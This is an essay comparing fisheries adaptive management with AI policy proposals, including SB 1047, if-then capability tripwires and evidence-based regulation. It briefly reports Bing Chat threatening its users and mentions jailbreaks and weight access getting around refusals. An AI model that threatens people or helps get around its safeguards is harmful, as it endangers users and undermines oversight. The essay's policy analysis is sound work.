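# Evidence-based AI policy and adaptive management

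## Passive and active learning in adaptive management, from 1978

Since 2024, researchers and officials have disagreed over how much evidence of harm governments need before they regulate advanced AI. Some want strong evidence first. Others answer that waiting is also risky, and that some rules would produce the missing evidence. Adaptive management, a body of work from fisheries and wildlife ecology, offers useful terms for describing these proposals, though the parties do not use those terms themselves.

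Adaptive management means managing an uncertain system so that the results of each decision improve the next one. C. S. Holling, an ecologist at the University of British Columbia, led the group that wrote the first book on it. The project grew out of a workshop in early 1974 and drew on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, with support from the United Nations Environment Programme. Agencies at the time tended to survey a site, predict what a project would do to it, and write the rules before work began. Holling, Bazykin and colleagues (1978), in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, thought ecosystems were too changeable for this approach. They wanted scientists and managers to build a rough computer model together, do research to fill its gaps, and keep monitoring and revising after the decision. IIASA's *Expect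 the Unexpected* (1979), a summary for officials, reported about 30 trials of the approach since 1974.

The idea that a manager might choose an action partly to learn from its results came from the mathematics of fishing. Two of Holling's co-authors, Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn, had been working on it for some years. In *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, Walters and Hilborn (1975) took a standard equation linking the number of spawning fish to the number of young that later join the stock, and asked how to vary the harvest to learn the equation's parameters. In *Ecological Optimization and Adaptive Management*, Walters and Hilborn (1978) reviewed the wider theory of optimal harvesting and the prospects for making good decisions under uncertainty.

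Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, introduced the problem with the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. Records from 1939 to 1973 showed that when more adults spawned, more fish returned four years later, roughly in proportion. But managers had never let very large numbers spawn in those years, so the data fitted both a curve that turned down just beyond the observed range and one that kept rising. The obvious way to find out which was right was to let more fish spawn. Some biologists objected that fishermen would lose catch and confidence in the managers, and that basic research could settle the matter without disturbing anyone. Walters took the worry about fishermen seriously, but he thought the faith in research was misplaced because some of the important processes, such as disease on crowded spawning grounds, appear only when the whole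 population is large. Waiting would mean lost harvest and leave the question unanswered.

### Passive, active and neither

Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, distinguish three ways of adapting:

- **Trial and error.** Early choices are more or less haphazard, and later ones come from whatever worked better.
- **Passive adaptive management.** The manager builds the single best model that the data allow, acts as though it were correct, and revises it as results come in.
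- **Active adaptive management.** The manager keeps several models in play and picks a policy that balances short-term performance against the long-term value of knowing which model, if any, is right.

A fourth approach is often mistaken for adaptive management. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Other Operational Issues*, a chapter of its technical guide for federal managers, calls it management based on resource status, or status-based management. For example, an agency counts ducks each year, cuts the hunting quota when the count is low and raises it when the count is high. But it never revises its model of how ducks respond to hunting, so after twenty years of counts it may still be using its original rule.

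Writers use the other terms loosely. Williams (2011), in *Passive and active adaptive management*, calls the distinction between passive and active "key but somewhat ambiguous". Rist, Campbell and Frost (2012), in *Adaptive management*, found that some papers defined the active form by simultaneous trials, others by learning as a stated goal, and others by quantitative modelling. Walters and Holling's version has the advantage of being usable in calculations.

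They criticize passive policies for two reasons. First, a passive policy tends to confound the effects of management with those of everything else that was changing at the time. Some fisheries have more than fifty years of monitoring data, and their scientists still argue bitterly about whether fishing or the environment caused the declines. Second, the right model and the wrong model may make the same predictions for as long as the manager acts on the wrong one. For example, if managers hold spawning at its historical level, both sockeye curves will keep fitting the data each year. More monitoring does not help, because the models' predictions differ only under conditions that the policy prevents.

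Walters and Holling's main example is the Florida Everglades, where dikes and canals had altered the flow of water and wading birds had declined drastically. A plan in the 1970s to deliver fixed quotas of water to the national park did not bring the birds back. Congress authorised tests of other delivery schemes in 1983, and in 1985 water managers adopted the Rainfall Plan, which released water in roughly its natural seasonal pattern. This was a large disturbance, and people called it an experiment. It was also passive, because it rested on a single hypothesis, that the birds needed the natural pattern.

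At least two other hypotheses could explain the decline. White ibis may have been moving their nests to the Carolinas, in which case conditions there would have contributed to the decline. Or the birds may have depended on shallow marshes at the edge of the system, which farming and building had drained and which lay mostly outside the plan's reach. If either hypothesis was right, the birds would not recover, and monitoring only the experimental area would not show why. An active plan would have started from all three hypotheses and might have covered a different area with different manipulations. The ambiguity remained seven years later, when Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, expected the new, more detailed Everglades models to show that water management could explain the decline, but not to rule out either rival explanation.

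### When an experiment is worth its cost

Experiments use resources and may fail, so none of this shows that experimenting is a good idea in a particular case. Walters and Holling propose that the rival camps stop arguing over whose model is right and list the value of each policy under each hypothesis. Their simplest table is for a harvested population that may be well below its most productive size.

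| Policy | Current stock is best | A larger stock would be best |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Experimentally increase the stock | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Each number is an expected long-term value, scaled so that present management is worth 1.0. Let p be the probability that the current stock is already best. The experiment is then worth 0.5p + 2.0(1 − p), or 2 − 1.5p, which exceeds 1.0 whenever p is below 2/3. So a manager who thinks the current stock is probably best, with p = 0.6, should still experiment.

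Adding a bonus for learning from the experiment would count that learning twice, because the 0.5 already accounts for finding out that the idea was bad and going back. To fill in the bottom row, an analyst has to simulate the noisy data that would come in, the gradual shift of the odds, and the eventual move to whichever policy turns out to be best.

The table also gives the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the manager learns something before making it. At even odds, the experiment has an expected value of 1.25. A manager who learned the truth beforehand would choose correctly either way and expect 1.5. Perfect advance knowledge is therefore worth 0.25, a quarter of the value of the present fishery, and no study that merely informs the choice can be worth more. Such a study may not exist, however. Walters and Holling hold that the only way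 to prove that a larger stock is more productive is to try it.

The case for experimenting depends on the table's entries. It disappears if a manager cares little about future harvests and so replaces the 2.0 with a small number. The 0.5 matters as much, because it assumes that the fishery can absorb the loss if the experiment fails. At even odds, the experiment stops being worthwhile if failure is worth less than zero, meaning that it does damage beyond wiping out the value of the fishery. Some decision makers would look mainly at the worst outcome in any case. Walters and Holling find that attitude hard to justify in someone who acts for a varied public, though they concede that decision theorists have no agreed procedure for turning such a table into the best public choice. They value the table partly because frustration with options that all look bad may lead scientists and managers to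 look for a less risky experiment.

### Ten units instead of one

A second table covers a situation where the agency can manage similar places separately, such as ten lakes. A new policy might work better than the baseline, and its effects on a lake wear off within a year.

| Policy, per unit per year | Conservative hypothesis | Optimistic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Experimental | 0.5 | 1.2 |

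These yearly values do not account for learning. If p is the current probability of the conservative hypothesis, the new policy is worth 1.2 − 0.7p, which exceeds 1.0 only when p is below 2/7, or about 0.29. A manager who ignores learning should treat every lake if p is below that figure and none if it is above.

Learning enters through p, which changes from year to year as results arrive. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

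p(t+1) = L(t)p(t) / P(t), where P(t) = L(t)p(t) + L′(t)[1 − p(t)]

Here L(t) is the likelihood of this year's results if the conservative hypothesis is true, L′(t) is their likelihood if the optimistic one is, and P(t) is their total probability, which averages the two likelihoods weighted by the old probability of each hypothesis. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by the likelihood of the results under that hypothesis, divided by P(t).

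Suppose p is 0.4 and the agency tries the new policy on one lake, which yields 1.2. With the noise variance of 0.25 that Walters and Holling assume, p drops to 0.20. If the agency treats all ten lakes instead, and their yields vary independently and average 1.2, p drops below one in 20,000. As long as the agency treats no lakes, both hypotheses predict a yield of 1.0, so L equals L′ and p stays at 0.4, which illustrates the second complaint about passive policies.

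At p = 0.4, a treated lake yields 0.92 on average, so treating all ten lowers that year's expected yield by 0.8. In return, there is a 60% chance of discovering an improvement that would add 2.0 a year across the ten lakes from then on. To find the best number of lakes to treat for each value of p, Walters and Holling work backward from the future, weighing this year's expected yield against the value of starting next year better informed. The best choice is to treat all ten up to a p of about 0.45, where the manager thinks the new policy is only slightly more likely than not to be an improvement, and progressively fewer above that. How sure the manager needs to be before acting depends on how much yield the errors would lose and how much time is left to learn, not on a test of statistical significance.

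In a single, unique system, the risk of experimenting often outweighs the value of learning, and experimenting comes out ahead in the first table only because the possible gain is so large. The case for experimenting is much stronger when there are many similar units, since a few can take the risk and all of them benefit. But the units must be reasonably independent. If the weather affects all ten lakes in the same way, ten good yields may be evidence of only one good year, and the best policy then treats fewer lakes and stops experimenting at a lower p.

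Experiments that change too little also do badly. In the calculations that Walters and Holling review for harvesting a single population, the best choice is either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change, because a small change lowers the yield without revealing much. This does not rule out treating only three lakes out of ten, since each of the three still gets the full treatment. A pilot can also be too small to show what one wants to know. When government biologists proposed testing the sockeye question on one or a few spawning sites, Walters and Hilborn replied that the test would miss fish spreading back to abandoned grounds. They had a precedent in the same river, where a landslide had nearly eliminated pink salmon from the upper basin. Walters relates that observers saw a few thousand spawners in one upriver tributary in the early 1950s, and that several million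 fish were returning by the late 1980s.

The U.S. Department of the Interior warns that learning cannot keep up if the system, or what people want from it, changes faster than the cycle of deciding, monitoring and assessing.

### How a programme explains away its failures

Canada's Salmonid Enhancement Program, a $300 million effort that began in 1974, had a sound plan. Officials described it as an experimental program that would spend ten years on pilot studies of different treatments, from habitat improvement to hatcheries, and then build whatever worked. But for engineering and economic reasons, most of the early money went into a set of large hatcheries. Staff monitored the fish well, tagging the young with coded wire and tracking how many survived at sea.

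At first the hatcheries did well. Then survival fell sharply at several, especially for chinook salmon, and stayed low. The programme's biologists blamed warm water in the North Pacific, which they said had hurt all young salmon since the late 1970s. Critics pointed out that wild salmon in the same ocean had shown no consistent decline. The programme's defenders replied that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warm water than wild fish, perhaps because they carried more of some disease that emerges in warm water.

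Walters and Holling call this a time-treatment interaction, where the effect of a treatment depends on when it starts. Detailed research cannot refute the defence, because ruling out one disease leaves the possibility of another mechanism. A set of hatcheries opened in different years could refute it. If each did well at first and then declined regardless of ocean conditions, the fault would lie with the hatcheries. This design would have needed about 25 years, and the programme had planned for ten. A few hatcheries did open later, and they appeared to be following the same decline. So even with careful monitoring and a rough comparison group, the programme could not establish whether its main investment worked, and its supporters had a reason to continue. Besides losing data, such a delay also postpones the alternatives.

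### The record in practice

Few agencies have run the experiments that the theory recommends. Over twenty years, Walters took part in 25 exercises to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Seven led to large-scale experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two others, the planners could not find a practical experiment. The rest either vanished or remained at the model-building stage indefinitely.

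He gives four reasons. Agencies kept refining their models in the belief that enough detail would make field tests unnecessary. They judged experiments too expensive or too dangerous. People in management and research defended existing programmes. Environmental interests also disagreed among themselves, particularly where an endangered species had prospered under the old regime and restoration would threaten it. Because he was a disappointed advocate of the method, his charge that managers and researchers acted out of self-interest deserves some caution. His counts are easier to believe because they reflect poorly on his own method.

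Walters partly accepts the objection that experiments are too costly or risky. To learn what drives Pacific halibut numbers, managers would have had to keep fishing hard while the stock declined, and he agrees that this was too risky. In other cases, he thinks people compared the experiment with a status quo that was not actually available. Power companies on the Hudson River could have tested their plants' effect on fish larvae by synchronising shutdowns, at a cost of several million dollars a year. But environmental groups were demanding cooling towers that might cost $1 billion, and even a 10% chance of having to build them is an expected cost of $100 million.

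Little had changed ten years later. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, most of which never produced an experimental programme. He attributed these failures to a lack of money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading such a project.

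A systematic review also supports this. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, found 1,336 articles on the subject, of which 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, of which 27 had quantitative results and 13 compared their results with an underlying model. Few of the 13 were described as active, only four had lasted more than ten years, and none was a fishery. The published literature may understate the activity, since another 58 articles described projects still being set up. Some projects succeeded, notably the management of North American waterfowl, which had run for 25 years and tested competing models against each other. Westgate and colleagues also point out that passive management is the logical choice where more information would hardly improve the outcome. Nobody had measured the benefit of adaptive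 management over ordinary management. Rist and colleagues examined 15 papers from 2009 that reported applying the approach, and found that nine claimed success but none compared it with a non-adaptive alternative.

A legal duty to learn does not guarantee learning either. California's Marine Life Protection Act required an adaptive approach to judging the state's marine reserves, and many interested parties helped choose the sites. But according to Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, there was little commitment to the monitoring needed to show which reserves, if any, were doing any good.

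## September 2024: a high standard of evidence, and if-then commitments

In late August 2024, California lawmakers passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which raised the question of how much evidence regulation needs. The bill covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of them. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests for "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would have been barred from releasing a model that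 posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm or materially enabling it. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill made some provision for learning. Developers would have written their own protocols and reviewed them annually. A state agency would have reset the computing threshold by the start of 2027 and every year after that, based partly on how much computing had gone into models that seemed likely to enable critical harm.

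Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought a threshold based on size might miss small, specialised models that were just as dangerous, while burdening large ones used for harmless tasks. He also insisted that any California law rest on "empirical evidence and science", and on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not say what finding would have been enough. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), issued the same day, named three experts who would help with the analysis, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release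 that leading AI experts had helped to craft the bill, and he rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis.

### The case for a high standard

On 24 September, five days before the veto, Li, Bommasani, Arora and 14 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They reasoned that significant legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers do not clearly understand the risks it addresses. They did not define "highly committal policy" or say how high the standard should be.

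"A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" describes current understanding of AI's risks as quite limited and sets five priorities: understanding the risks, making AI development more transparent, detecting dangers early, developing defences, and reducing the fragmentation of the AI community. Under the first, it recommends studying marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. If a chatbot tells someone how to make a toxin, for example, the marginal risk depends on how much further that person gets than with a search engine. SB 1047 contained a rougher version of this idea, excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

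Bommasani and colleagues expect significantly more powerful and risky models in the near future, and want an early-warning system as soon as possible. It would combine laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities with reports of adverse events after release. They say that transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and that a registry of capable models might also help. So they seem willing to accept some obligations meant to produce information, and to reserve the high standard of evidence for policy that commits a government further.

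It is hard to say where that line falls. SB 1047 had provisions on both sides, including required incident reports and a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Even a reporting rule has to specify which models it covers, and Bommasani and colleagues find no solid evidence behind the computing thresholds that the European Union and the U.S. government chose. They ask for more rigorous studies to set such criteria but don't say whether transparency rules should wait for the results.

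The programme is meant to end in a blueprint that matches conditions in the world, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. Three milestones, none with a date, come first: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk in each category, and a taxonomy of possible interventions. The authors hope that people who disagree about how likely a large cyberattack is can still agree on what to do under given conditions.

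### A rule about weapons advice

Eleven days earlier, Holden Karnofsky had published a detailed example of such a pairing in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank where he was a visiting scholar. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and there must be a delay if they are not. Karnofsky had helped to develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and three leading developers had already published frameworks along these lines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks.

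His example is an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to, but the model would make that expertise available to anyone who could use it. The tripwire, his term for the capability that triggers the safeguards, is the ability to coach a malicious actor to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the primer's notes, the illustrative actor probably has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A substantial chance might mean more than 10%. The primer does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, later looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial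 chance of causing more than $10 billion.

Once a model has the capability, the commitment requires two safeguards. The developer must deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined actor from getting the advice. It must also store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Secure storage is necessary even if the model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because someone who has the weights can undo that training. In 2024 users could also get around refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, and nobody knew when developers would solve that problem. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards must not deploy the model or even store it. In practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

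It is harder to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes four kinds of test, starting with the most informative and ending with the cheapest:

1. Give novices some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that has only search engines and textbooks. This would measure marginal risk directly, but it would be far too dangerous to run.
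2. Set novices laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans.
3. Replace the model with a human expert who advises novices by text chat. This shows which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, and the transcripts supply questions for automated tests.
4. Test whether the model can answer questions about chemistry and biology.

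Most tests at the time were of the last kind. They can show that a model is safe, because one that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to coach a novice through the whole job. But a good score does not show that a model is dangerous, so these tests become uninformative as models improve. In the *Sketch*, Karnofsky proposes preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one, the model would have to walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no better test would be left, so he thinks developers should act as though it may well have the dangerous capability.

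Any test can understate a model's capabilities if the testers did not try the right prompts or tools, or overstate them if the model memorised similar problems. To allow for understatement, developers can act when a model comes near the tripwire. Anthropic, for example, planned to test its models each time their effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to leave a buffer, so that a model that set off the alarm would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the level that worried it. A model just below the alarm at one test would then still be short of that level at the next, provided that capabilities grew about as smoothly as Anthropic assumed in setting the buffer. Karnofsky concedes that probably no one will ever be able to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability.

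### What people must still agree on

People who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can accept the same rule, because those who expect them later also expect the rule to cost less. Suppose that testing costs a company $1 million a year and that safeguards, if needed, cost another $50 million. Someone who sees a 2% chance that a model will reach the tripwire this year expects the rule to cost $2 million, while someone who sees a 60% chance expects it to cost $31 million and thinks the money well spent. The newsletter Transformer, which noted the Bommasani blueprint's close resemblance to if-then commitments, called the approach "worldview-agnostic" for this reason.

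People who disagree about AI risk still have to agree on an if-then commitment's threshold, test and response, and each can revive the original dispute. A rule that applies once a model passes a laboratory test is very different from one that applies after an attack, but the blueprint's "specific demonstrated harms" would allow either. People who expect danger soon will want a wide buffer, which sceptics will see as a source of false alarms. Karnofsky doubts that the framework can be cautious enough for some of those who think the risks are huge and imminent.

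The response can also have drawbacks. Anyone can remove a model's protections once its developer publishes the weights, so the weapons tripwire might rule out open release. Open release has large benefits, and the Carnegie Endowment primer does not settle whether a ban would be worth losing them. The primer also suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would let a company stop complying if a rival without such limits was close to building a more capable model. The clause would protect careful companies from falling behind, but it would also release them from the commitment when competition was strongest.

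If-then commitments also differ in who sets and enforces them. The newsletter Transformer distinguishes between leaving commitments to companies, requiring companies to write and keep their own, and having governments write them. SB 1047 took the second approach, which Transformer favoured. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He wanted regulation eventually, stricter than companies would choose for themselves, but in 2024 he thought it was too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments.

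Karnofsky also accepts that if-then rules do not suit every risk. They are meant for catastrophes that can be prevented. Scams, discrimination and misinformation, all on Bommasani and colleagues' list of risks to study, mostly do damage through many smaller incidents. Karnofsky thinks noticing and reacting may work better for such harms.

### What a fixed trigger leaves unlearned

In adaptive management terms, a fixed if-then rule is status-based management. The developer measures what its model can do, much as a wildlife agency counts ducks, and applies the safeguards the rule prescribes. Even perfect measurements would not show whether the tripwire is in the right place or whether the safeguards would prevent an attack.

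Red-teaming, in which a team tries to defeat the safeguards before release, partly fills this gap by showing whether the safeguards hold against the methods the team thinks of. But it does not test the theory behind the rule, which is that would-be attackers mainly lack expert advice. The experiment with a human adviser does test this theory. If novices still could not finish the tasks with an expert advising them, a model that merely matched the expert would be less dangerous than the rule assumes. The Carnegie Endowment primer mentions this as a side benefit. The experiment is a study to inform policy, though, and active adaptive management would mean choosing the policy itself partly for what it would reveal.

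The Bommasani blueprint is also status-based, since it is a table of conditions and responses. It proposes research on defences as well as on risks, but none of its milestones includes checking whether the responses worked or revising the table afterwards. Its research programme resembles the biologists' proposal to study the Fraser River sockeye before disturbing the fishery. The case for studying first is stronger for AI in one respect. The salmon managers never allowed the large runs in question, but AI companies keep building stronger models without waiting for new rules, so tests and incident reports can reveal a growing risk before governments restrict anything. However, how well a restriction works and what drawbacks it has will stay largely unknown until somebody tries it.

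Adaptive management can include triggers. The U.S. Department of the Interior advises managers to identify thresholds in advance and decide what to do if one is reached. In the same step, managers compare the predicted results of their actions with the observed results. A developer that made this comparison, and revised its thresholds and safeguards accordingly, would be practising passive adaptive management.

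### Releasing commitments early

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for this kind of revision. He says mature risk management could take decades, while AI companies release products before they fully understand them, see what goes wrong and improve them. He wants companies to treat safety commitments the same way, because imperfect practice "could indeed be the fastest way to gather data". He thinks critics should worry less about a framework's lack of rigour than about how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions it lists. By December 2024, Anthropic had revised its policy after gaining experience with it, but there had been few other public updates.

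The argument is convincing for practical questions, because a company that tries to keep a commitment will soon find out which tests are too slow, how many security staff it needs and which instructions nobody can follow. It is less convincing about whether the safeguards prevent catastrophes. Customers complain about a bad product, but usually nothing happens when a safeguard against a rare disaster is bad. A year without a catastrophe could therefore mean that the safeguard is good, that it is bad, or that the model was never dangerous. This also makes revisions hard to judge from outside. Anthropic's changes gave it more flexibility, which could reflect a lesson learned or a wish for fewer constraints.

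Companies could learn faster by deliberately varying their tests and safeguards and comparing the results, as an agency might by managing each of ten lakes differently. Karnofsky hopes developers will try different ways of meeting the same commitment, but he does not propose choosing the variations for what developers could learn from them. The lakes are also a poor comparison where one company's failure could hurt everyone.

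Karnofsky discloses in the December essay that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help craft its safety strategy. His view that unpolished commitments are acceptable for now suits these companies, though his view that governments should eventually regulate them more strictly than they would regulate themselves is less welcome to them.

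Karnofsky thinks governments would find it much harder to release policies early. A company can publish a new version of its policy whenever it learns something, but each change to a law means a new political battle, perhaps with a different balance of power. Handing the job to an agency is also hard to reverse, since taking its powers away could require another battle. He suggests that lawmakers could instead require companies to publish risk practices with certain broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. They could also set up institutes that hire experts and publish advice but cannot enforce it, or give courts general guidance on lawsuits over AI harms. SB 1047 had already combined a publication requirement of this kind with a computing threshold that an agency would update each year, though only the legislature could have changed its ban on unreasonably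 risky releases.

Policymakers may learn little from a rule that is easy to change if nobody has decided what should change it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) urges policymakers to draw on adaptive management. It reviewed the adaptation mechanisms in existing frameworks, including a voluntary U.S. risk framework and China's interim rules for generative AI, and found that none specified what type of information would lead to a change. An if-then commitment is better in one respect, because it states which finding would trigger the safeguards. Karnofsky's example does not state which finding would move the tripwire, although his ladder of tests suggests one, that novices fail even with a human expert to help them.

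## 2025: missing evidence as a reason to regulate

In February 2025, the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They accept that policy needs evidence, but object that requiring strong evidence for all regulation also blocks the rules that would produce that evidence. They were answering Newsom's veto message and the September 2024 article by Bommasani and co-authors, among others, and found the article's milestones too vague to act on. The AI Risk Repository, a public database that classifies the risks discussed in the literature, already offered the kind of taxonomy the article called for.

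### Who produces the evidence

Companies choose much of what outsiders learn about AI. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that led to them. Casper and colleagues note that before 2020 the code and methods behind most leading systems were broadly available.

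Some harms are also harder to study than others. Developers can train a language model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still describe members of that group in subtly different terms. AI researchers come mostly from a few countries, and Western work on fairness tends to concentrate on race and gender, so it may miss caste discrimination in India. Unprecedented harms have no record to study. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of that record. Those warnings were also evidence, so the example supports counting more kinds of evidence more than it supports acting without any.

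*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), which restates the argument for general readers, cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities. The study found that 88% of the AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. This is a weak measure of the companies' influence on research, because it counts a small grant years ago the same as a current salary and cannot show which findings the money changed.

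A high bar for evidence will therefore neglect some risks, especially subtle or unprecedented ones and those that only companies can see. It is less clear that the evidence as a whole understates the danger. Hiscott concedes that some AI leaders publicise the risks of their own technology, perhaps to gain influence over regulators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested at the time of his veto, drew much of its new evidence of danger from the companies' own reports. OpenAI, for instance, wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats. But companies made many of these disclosures voluntarily and could stop making them.

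### Process and substance

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about their work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to go ahead with process regulation.

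If a computing threshold covers too many models, a ban based on it may keep useful models off the market, while a registration rule would make some companies fill in forms that regulators did not need. Casper and colleagues consider the risk from registration "practically negligible". They say less about a threshold that covers too few models. A small, specialised model below the threshold would stay unregistered, which is the same gap that Newsom saw in SB 1047.

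They propose 15 objectives for governments. Sorted by the information each would yield, they are:

| Information | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Which systems exist, and at what scale | Model registration; specifications and basic facts; records of computing resources |
| How dangerous the systems are | Government AI institutes; developers' own risk assessments; independent risk assessments |
| What precautions developers take | Plans to reduce risks to society; security measures; shutdown procedures |
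| What happens in use | Monitoring reports after release; labels on AI-generated content; incident reports |
| Whether the other information is reliable and reaches people | Access to documents for the public and authorities; comparison of developers' documents in court; whistleblower protections |

Nine of the 15 regulatory goals are requirements to document something. Without such requirements, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, because an engineer's email about a defect may later be shown to a jury. Casper and colleagues would require developers to produce the documents, release redacted versions to the public, and give full versions to the authorities. Courts could then compare a defendant's practices with those of its competitors. They expect this to make developers compete on safety, and call it the 7D effect, for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation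 of Dangerous Deeds".

A developer who must write a risk assessment can still choose easy tests, and has more reason to do so if a court may read the results. Independent assessors and whistleblowers therefore matter more than the written assessments. Bommasani and colleagues cite as a warning a New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Few visibly complied. Too much paperwork can also be a problem. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to U.S. agencies, refers to earlier work on information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

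### Seven jurisdictions in February 2025

Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions on each objective. Adding up their scores gives this picture for February 2025:

| Jurisdiction | Fully met | Partly met | Proposed only | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
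| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States scored only for having an AI institute, and the American institute was in doubt after President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents.

All of Brazil's points come from a bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 but that had not become law. The Chamber of Deputies was still discussing it on 1 October 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Casper and colleagues say that Canada's AI and Data Act failed in a House of Commons committee, but according to DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025), it died with all other unfinished bills when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. Neither detail changes the ranking.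 A more important limit is that the scores count rules, so a country can get a full mark for incident reporting even if no one has reported an incident.

### What early evidence is worth

Whether a reporting rule is worth its cost depends on when the evidence arrives and what people do with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI risk has a 0.2 probability of being serious. If it is serious and nobody acts, the loss will be 60. A substantive rule would prevent the loss but cost 20, whether or not the risk was serious.

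| Choice | Cost if serious | Cost if not serious | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and never act | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| Act now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Learn the truth early, then decide | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Learn the truth after half the loss, then decide | 50 | 0 | 10 |

Without further information, waiting is better than acting, as people who want a high standard of evidence would say. But perfect early information lowers the expected cost from 12 to 4, a saving of 8, so a reporting rule that provides this information at a cost of 2 is worth adopting.

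If the evidence arrives after half the loss has occurred, society has already lost 30 and must still pay 20 to prevent the rest. The information is then worth only 2, and the rule breaks even. In general, if a fraction f of the loss occurs before the evidence arrives, the information is worth 8 − 12f, which falls to zero when f is two-thirds. This problem affects incident reports more than tests before release, because incident reports usually follow harm.

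Inaccurate reports also make the information less valuable. Suppose the reports arrive early but miss half of the serious risks and raise a false alarm for one in eight of the others. If the government acts on every alarm, the expected loss is 10, and the information is again worth 2. So unless independent checks correct the biases that Casper and colleagues describe, those biases also weaken the case for their remedy.

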